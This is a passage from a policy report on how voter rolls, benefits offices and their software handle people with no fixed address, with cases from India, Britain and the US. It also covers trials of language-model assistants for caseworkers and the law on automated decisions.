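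After protests, Singh said on 6 November that officials would use the voter card alongside Aadhaar rather than replace Aadhaar with it. Requiring both could exclude more people than requiring the voter card alone. If 3% of those entitled can't use Aadhaar and 5% are missing from the electoral roll, a scheme that accepted only voter cards would exclude 5%, while one that required both documents would exclude between 5% and 8%, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

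No formal order had appeared by 16 November, and it was still unclear which benefits Singh meant. If the change covered only the new scheme, it might affect few people, because the scheme replaces a programme that mainly trained village councils. The change would matter far more if it applied to rations or pensions, which the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi fears could be next. A civil society group has asked the government to promise that welfare will not depend on being on the voter roll, according to *Civil society group urges Centre to delink welfare benefits from voter roll* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

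Children and non-citizen residents would lose out under a strict rule, because only adult citizens can get voter cards. A worker whom an officer had marked as "shifted" while he was away would still have his card, but he might also lose out if the welfare office checked the number against the current roll instead of only reading it. Pavement dwellers who never got onto the roll would have no card to show.

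When several benefits rely on one register, its errors harm fewer people but harm each of them more. Suppose a million people each receive five benefits. If five offices check them separately and each wrongly removes a random 2%, about 96,000 people lose at least one benefit, but almost nobody loses all five. If all five offices rely on one register that wrongly omits 2%, only 20,000 people lose benefits, but they lose all five. The total is 100,000 lost benefits either way, but a family can usually cope with losing one payment for a month much better than with losing all of them.

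The single register also has an advantage, because one correction could restore all five benefits if every office receives it. Separate checks protect people without an address less than this example suggests, because the same missing address can cause a refusal at each of the five offices.

### Do people stay away?

In a British study, Understanding Patient Data collected 111 survey forms from Gypsies, Roma and Travellers and held 11 focus groups with 86 people. Of the 104 who answered the question, 76 (73%) said it was important or very important for health services to record their ethnicity. But some people in every focus group were reluctant to state theirs, with fewer in the Roma groups. The most common reason they gave was that doing so would "only lead to bad things".

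Both findings can be true, because a person can want better services for a community without wanting to tick the box themselves. Most participants who held back feared rude or worse treatment from health staff, which better data protection would not prevent. Others feared that information would reach another service. One woman waited nearly 20 years to get help with her mental health because she thought social workers would take her children if she said she was depressed. The clinic could not have promised complete secrecy, since British health staff have to act if they think a child is at risk.

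Most of the study's participants came through community organisations, and most were women, so its percentages may not hold for Gypsies, Roma and Travellers in general. Only two survey respondents said they were homeless, and two said they travelled for part of the year. Fear can't explain most of the missing data, because 74% of the 103 people who answered said health services never or hardly ever recorded their ethnicity.

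American research gives better evidence that people avoid benefits. In December 2018, when the government was planning to count more benefits against people who applied for permanent residence, the Urban Institute surveyed adults in immigrant families. About one in seven, and about one in five of those on low incomes, said that they or a relative had avoided a benefit in the past year for fear of harming an application. These figures are self-reported, and some people may not have qualified for the benefit they avoided.

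The economists Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang studied how people responded to the government reusing police data. When local police arrested anyone, a programme called Secure Communities automatically checked that person's fingerprints against immigration records. The programme reached counties at different times from 2008, so Alsan and Yang could compare counties that had it with those that did not yet. They found that enrolment in food stamps and subsidised health insurance fell among Hispanic citizens, who could not be deported themselves but might have relatives who could.

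No one has made a comparable measurement for the Medicaid transfers yet. Fox News reports that the states that sued predicted a "chilling effect" on enrolment, but other changes to Medicaid since 2025 will make that effect hard to isolate. No one has measured how many homeless people avoid shelters because of data sharing, either. Some of them would have to sleep outside, where police can still see them.

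Alsan and Yang found that enrolment fell less in sanctuary cities. This suggests that people are more willing to claim benefits where they trust local officials not to help with deportation, although sanctuary cities may differ in other ways. A city can keep that trust only while it controls the records, and New York may now have to give some of its records to a court.

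## Which arrangements work without a fixed address?

An office that stops asking for an address usually has to ask for something else, which creates a new record. If an electoral roll lists the lamp post a man sleeps beside, he can vote, but immigration officers could use the same entry to find him at night. Most people also need more than one substitute, because an address has several uses. An election officer can look for the voter at the lamp post, but nobody can send him a letter there.

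### Recording a place that isn't a house

India's electoral manual lets officers enrol people who sleep in sheds or on pavements, even on land they have no right to occupy. Chief Election Commissioner Gyanesh Kumar explained in NDTV's *Why Several Voters' Homes Listed As "House Number 0"?* (2025) that their address is where they sleep, such as a roadside or under a bridge. Officials in West Bengal have used lamp posts as addresses, and Delhi's roll gives homeless voters the house number 0.

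Zero is a poor choice of house number because it can mean several things. The News Minute's *Bihar SIR rolls reveal 2,92,048 voters with house number '0'* found that about 0.4% of the voters it checked on Bihar's 2025 draft roll had the house number 0, 00 or 000. Kumar said the Election Commission gives a notional number to homes that the local council has not numbered. But a state election official said the website fills in a zero when voters leave the box empty, and called these entries errors.

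The Election Commission of India's instructions allow notional house numbers but require the electoral roll to mark them as notional, according to The News Minute's *CEC Gyanesh Kumar’s defence on Bihar’s ‘0’ house numbers not convincing*. The standard mark is an N before the number. Without it, an officer can't tell whether a voter lives under a bridge, lives in an unnumbered house, or has a house number that somebody forgot to enter.

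Some officers in Bihar grouped many voters at one address instead of using notional numbers. In three constituencies with about a million voters, The Reporters' Collective found over 80,000 people registered at addresses shared by 20 or more voters. In one village, officials had registered 509 people from different castes at a single house that did not exist. The villagers had homes, but the homes had no numbers. They kept their votes, but any fraud check that looks for crowded addresses would flag all of them.

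S. Y. Quraishi, a former Chief Election Commissioner, thinks a homeless voter's entry on the electoral roll should name a specific place, such as the shop he sleeps outside. Officers can then look for him there before removing him from the roll. But a precise entry also helps anyone else who wants to find him. An election office could reduce this risk by keeping the exact location in its own files and publishing only the polling area.

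In 2016, Mongolia's postal service adopted location codes from the British company what3words, which divides the world into three-metre squares and gives each square three words. A herder can read the code for his tent off a phone without waiting for an official to assign an address. But the code identifies the place where the tent stands, so he needs a new one after every move. People also make mistakes with the words. Mountain Rescue England and Wales told the BBC in 2021 that it had received 45 wrong locations in 12 months, though that figure is not an error rate.

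Mongolian herders also register with a local district, where officials count each household's animals every December. This establishes which office is responsible for a family without officials having to track where its tent is. Registration works less well for people who leave the district for good. From 2017 to 2020, the capital, Ulaanbaatar, stopped registering most new arrivals from the countryside, and people who came anyway had trouble getting services.

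### Getting a message through

A care-of address is the simplest way to receive post, but Kirkby and colleagues found that people who use one still miss letters. People who collect their post from a counter don't have to rely on a relative to pass it on. British post offices hold domestic letters for two weeks and ask for identification at collection, so a family that comes back after three weeks or has lost its papers can't collect them. Ireland's postal service has offered homeless people a free address at a post office since 2019.

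France's welfare centres and approved charities do more, because the address they provide also counts for benefits and voting. They can normally cancel it if someone does not visit or phone for three months. This is a sensible way to clear out abandoned mailboxes, but it means people without a home have to check in regularly, much as the old travel permits required.

Phones suit people who move, and there is good evidence that text messages work. In a New York experiment that Alissa Fishbane, Aurélie Ouss and Anuj Shah reported in *Science* in 2020, text reminders reduced missed court appearances by 21%. Reminders could go only to people who had given a phone number. The British government's *Digital Inclusion Action Plan* (2025) cites an estimate that 1.6 million people in the country live offline. In 2018, only 38% of Gypsies and Travellers in one study had a household internet connection,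 compared with 86% of the general population, though some of those without one may have used mobile data.

Contacting people in more than one way usually works best. If a letter reaches 40% of people and a text reaches 60%, sending both reaches 76%, provided the failures are unrelated. In practice the share will be lower, because someone who has just lost a flat may lose a phone contract too. An office that collects several phone numbers and relatives' addresses also builds a list of people who know where the claimant is. It should probably use these details only for messages and delete them when the claim ends.

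### Showing that someone lives here

In Britain, a homeless person can register to vote by making a declaration of local connection. They name a place where they spend a substantial part of their time, such as a park bench or a day centre. They also give an address for letters or agree to collect them from the registration office, and they have to renew the declaration every year. The arrangement relies mainly on the person's word, and a false statement is an offence. It suits someone who stays around one town much better than a family that moves through several districts in a year.

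India relies on night visits by officers to register homeless voters, which can reach many people when officials make an effort. NDTV (2013) reported that the number of homeless voters on Delhi's roll had risen from 62 to over 7,000 in about a year, after a registration drive with charities. The 2011 census had counted roughly 47,000 homeless people in the city, including children, so the drive may have missed most of the adults.

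Individual applications are less reliable. Deccan Herald spoke to Ashok, who slept at a shelter in east Delhi and had applied for a voter card three times without getting one or being told why. He was applying again in a special drive, along with more than 250 others.

Scroll.in's *Delhi SIR process to include persons whose homes have been demolished* reports that before the 2026 revision of Delhi's electoral roll, the city's chief electoral officer promised that officers would visit registered addresses even if one was "a pillar under a flyover". He also promised a plan for people whose homes the authorities had demolished. Campaigners asked the Delhi High Court to order a special procedure for homeless people and those whose homes had been demolished. Prasad (2026), in *Mechanism For Inclusion Already Exists*, reports that the judges refused because they thought the existing procedure was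 adequate. They pointed to an extract from the draft roll that listed homeless voters at house number 0, and noted that the petitioner had given no figures for people left out. The extract shows that some officers followed the procedure, but not how many homeless people they missed.

Bela Estate, where the draft roll kept only one of 729 voters, gives reason for doubt. After Biswas reported on the deletions, the registration office replied that the authorities had demolished the homes in 2022–23, so the voters no longer lived at their registered address. Rahul Gandhi, the opposition leader, visited and said that the residents had stayed after the demolition. One of the deleted voters, a 74-year-old woman, had voted in the 2025 state election. A few visits at night could have established whether the voters still lived there.

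Night visits also have drawbacks. A night watchman will fail the check if he is at work, and a herder may be at another pasture. People who are hiding for their safety may not want any official to come looking for them, particularly if neighbours see the visit.

### Enrolling a whole group

During the revision of West Bengal's electoral roll, the Election Commission decided to enrol voters from three tribal communities, the Birhor, Toto and Sabar, without asking them for documents (News On AIR, *Election Commission orders automatic inclusion of Birhor, Toto, and Sabar tribes*, January 2026). Local officials list eligible people and where they live, and the district election officer approves them. These voters don't need a link to the 2002 roll, so they can enrol even if their parents never registered.

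The groups are small. Millennium Post's *Election Commission clears enrolment of PVTGs in Bengal rolls* gives estimates of about 300 Birhors, 1,700 Totos, 14,000 Kheria Sabars and just over 100,000 Lodha Sabars. Together they equal less than 0.2% of the number of voters on the state's draft roll, so even a fairly careless list could add few ineligible voters. The order doesn't show whether enrolment works for people who move, because many members of these groups are settled, including most Totos, who live in one village.

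Group enrolment lets people prove that they belong to a community instead of proving their own history. According to National Herald's *Bengal SIR*, district offices were supposed to issue emergency tribe certificates to people who lacked them. That makes group enrolment easier than the certificate rule that blocked welfare for other denotified tribes, but it doesn't help anyone whose community is missing from the order. A pavement dweller in Kolkata who lacked the same papers still had to go through the ordinary procedure. The Commission also relaxed its document checks for sex workers, transgender people and monks, so officials can make allowances for circumstances as well as for tribe.

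Under the order, officials are now listing Lodhas and Kheria Sabars by name and settlement so that they can vote, which is uncomfortable given both communities' history with the state. Colonial officials listed the Lodhas as a criminal tribe, and police suspicion of the Kheria Sabars lasted long after independence. In 1998 Budhan Sabar, a Kheria Sabar man, died in police custody in Purulia, and his death helped start the modern campaign for denotified tribes. The lists would be safer if the election office destroyed them after updating the roll.

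It is unclear from the public record how many people from the three groups reached the final roll because of the order.

### Having someone vouch

When someone has no document that proves who they are, an office can ask a person it trusts to confirm their identity. Britain's Government Digital Service (2022) interviewed people who couldn't use an important service because they lacked such documents, including people who had fled violent homes without their papers. Official British guidance lets services accept a vouch from a suitable person, whose own identity they must also check. This takes staff time, and the Government Digital Service says call centres and face-to-face checks cost far more than online ones.

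A shelter in Delhi used vouching to help register about 600 homeless people as voters. According to The Hindu, the charity that ran it put forward only people who had slept there for a long time and whom its volunteers could vouch for. People who avoided the shelter had nobody to vouch for them. The charity also kept copies of the voter cards in case people lost the originals, which meant that someone who wanted a list of the shelter's residents could get one from the charity.

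Vouching may reach few people unless the office promotes it. India's Aadhaar scheme let people without documents enrol through an approved "introducer", but according to official figures from 2015, only about 219,000 of the first 835 million numbers, or roughly one in 3,800, were issued this way.

Canada has the best evidence on errors in vouching. Around 120,000 people voted in its 2011 election after another voter vouched for them. An audit for Elections Canada, led by Harry Neufeld, found serious procedural errors in 42% of the vouching cases it examined. Most involved missing or badly completed paperwork, and they did not show that the voters were ineligible. Parliament restricted vouching in 2014 and restored it in 2018. A simpler form would probably have prevented many of the errors without excluding anyone.

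Officials can also rely on a neighbour's word to remove people. Campaigners quoted by The Wire say that officers in Delhi asked only the neighbours before deleting people who had recently moved. An office that accepts another person's word as proof that someone lives in a place should require at least as much evidence before deciding that they have left.

### Software that accepts "none"

Even a good substitute for a fixed address fails if the software has no field for it. Leaving the address field blank is not enough, because a blank can mean that someone has no address or that a clerk forgot to ask. An office could store four values instead.

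| Stored value | Meaning | What the software should do |
|---|---|---|
| None | The person has no fixed address | Use another way to make contact, and leave address checks out of any score |
| Unnumbered | There is a home but no house number | Keep directions or a map point |
| Unknown | Nobody has asked, or the answer is missing | Ask, without treating the gap as suspicious |
| Withheld | The person has an address but sharing it is dangerous | Hide it from other offices |

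An office can lose information when it groups people in different situations together. In Delhi, officers did not collect forms from 4.76 million voters, and 91% of those voters were in one category that included people who had moved, people nobody could find and people who missed the deadline, according to NDTV. Each group needs a different response, but the total doesn't show how many voters are in each.

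When software cannot match a record, it should send the case to a person before anything happens to the claim or vote. West Bengal shows that this is both valuable and difficult. Reviewers there went through about six million flagged names and found more than 3.2 million of the voters eligible, according to News On AIR's *EC releases full voter list under judicial review in West Bengal* (2026). If a flag from the software had been enough to remove someone, over half of those removals would have been wrong by the reviewers' standard.

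But the state had too many flagged cases to review well. ThePrint reported that officials had marked about 15.2 million voters for hearings and heard nearly 14.2 million of them. At ten minutes each, those hearings would take about 2.4 million hours. The Reporters' Collective found that officials in several states abandoned checks on suspicious cases because there were so many, and left local officers to use their discretion without a clear protocol. An office therefore has to test how many cases its software will flag before using it, so that it can hire enough reviewers or loosen the matching rules.

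Appeals can't make up for a bad first review if they take too long. *Of 38 Lakh Appeals, 22 Lakh Filed By Excluded Voters* (Jain, 2026) reports that people had filed 3.8 million appeals in West Bengal by September 2026. Excluded voters filed 2.2 million of them, and the other 1.6 million challenged the inclusion of voters. In June, *Why a scholar of citizenship is taking on Bengal SIR exclusions* (Gupta, 2026) reported that the state government was already excluding deleted voters from welfare schemes while most appeals were undecided. A safer rule would keep a person's existing benefits in place until their appeal is decided.

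Offices should also measure errors separately for people without an address. They can recruit testers through shelters, Traveller charities and herders' associations instead of waiting for enough people without an address to turn up in an ordinary pilot. As a rule of thumb, if n people try a system and none fails, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n. With 100 testers and no failures, the office can be fairly confident that the rate is under 3%. Testers recruited through charities may find the system easier than people with no support, so the real rate could be higher.

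### Why silence is weak evidence

Offices often treat a missing reply as a sign that someone no longer qualifies. It is a weaker sign when the person's post is unreliable. Suppose 5% of claimants no longer qualify and none of them reply. Among those who still qualify, 90% reply if they have reliable post and 30% if they don't.

If a claimant with reliable post doesn't reply, the chance that they no longer qualify is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10), or about 34%. For a claimant with unreliable post, it is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.70), or about 7%. If an office ends the claim of everyone in the second group who doesn't reply, it will be wrong about 93% of the time.

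Before ending a claim, a benefits office could text and call the person, contact any known caseworker, and look for recent signs that the person is alive and nearby, such as a doctor's appointment. This would cost money, and the office would continue paying some people who had moved abroad or found work. Checking for recent signs would also require data from other agencies, although a yes-or-no answer would usually be enough.

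A less expensive arrangement is to make lost benefits easy to restore. When people lose Medicaid because they didn't return a renewal form, American states must give them 90 days to return it without making a new application. This helps someone who finds out at the pharmacy that their cover has ended, as long as they know about the 90 days and can get through to the office.

### Can language models help with irregular cases?

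Language models can already turn a rambling account of where a family has been living into a clear note for a caseworker and explain in plain words which rule applies. Trials so far have mostly tested whether the models help advisers find the right answer.

Citizens Advice and a British government team built Caddy, an assistant that drafts answers for advisers from trusted guidance. A supervisor checks each draft before the adviser uses it. In a trial at six offices, the government found that Caddy halved advisers' response times and that 80% of its drafts needed no further editing. However, the government helped build the tool, and accuracy matters more than speed to a claimant with an unusual case.

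A randomised experiment by Jennah Gosciak, Allison Koenecke and colleagues, published in 2026, tested accuracy more directly. Caseworkers from charities in Los Angeles answered difficult but realistic questions about food stamps. They got 49% right without help and about 76% right with suggestions from a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time, so they evidently rejected many correct suggestions. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy by two-thirds on the questions that caseworkers normally found easiest.

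These results suggest that a model could be particularly useful where staff know least. That probably includes the rules for people with no address, because many jobcentre staff will rarely see a claim from one of them. A model could also be particularly risky there, because a caseworker who has never handled such a claim is less likely to notice a mistake that the model states confidently. Neither trial reported results for people without a fixed address. A promising trial also does not always lead to a working service. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions dropped several AI prototypes before 2025, including one meant to help work coaches.

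An office could sensibly start by having the model find the relevant rule, quote it and list what the claimant could offer instead of a utility bill, while a member of staff makes the decision. Claimants could use the same tool to prepare for an interview. The office should avoid keeping the full conversation, because a claimant explaining an unusual case may mention every place the family sleeps.

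### What the law requires

Several laws in Europe and Britain cover automated decisions, but they came into force at different times and some do not yet apply.

| Law | Applies from | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, crime prediction | 2 February 2025 | Bans predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits |
| EU AI Act, benefit systems | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | Risk management, checks for bias, records of use and human oversight |
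| EU data protection law, Article 22 | 25 May 2018 | Restricts solely automated decisions with serious effects |
| Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | 5 February 2026 for automated decisions | Allows more of these decisions, but people can challenge them and ask for a human |
| Britain's public sector equality duty | April 2011 | Public bodies must consider the effects on protected groups |

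The EU AI Act's rules on benefit systems cover AI that public authorities use to decide who gets essential help, or to reduce or reclaim it. Public bodies will have to assess the effects on groups the systems are likely to harm, and could count people without a fixed address among them, but the Act does not name them. Authorities have until August 2030 to make some older systems comply. The Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it would not normally apply to an online form that rejects an empty address box.

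Data protection law covers simpler software, but only when no person plays a meaningful part in the decision. In December 2023 the EU's top court narrowed one loophole by ruling that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office whose staff nearly always follow a risk score. Britain's new law keeps tighter limits on automated decisions that use sensitive data such as ethnicity, but a count of someone's recent moves is not sensitive data, even when it works as a proxy for ethnicity.

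Equality law has a similar gap, because mobility and homelessness are not protected characteristics in the Equality Act. British courts recognise Romany Gypsies and Irish Travellers as ethnic groups, so a member of either can argue that an address rule puts the group at a particular disadvantage. The office then has to justify the rule. Since January 2024, a woman with no Traveller ancestry who lives in a van has also been able to bring this claim, if the rule puts her at substantively the same disadvantage as the group. But she still has to show that the rule disadvantages Gypsies, Travellers or another protected group, and not only people without an address.

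Human rights law is broader, but it has not always helped. In 2008 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, heard the case of a man who had lost a disability payment when he became homeless. The judges accepted that the law could forbid discrimination based on homelessness, but ruled against him because they thought the government had a reasonable justification for paying the money only to disabled people who had somewhere to live.
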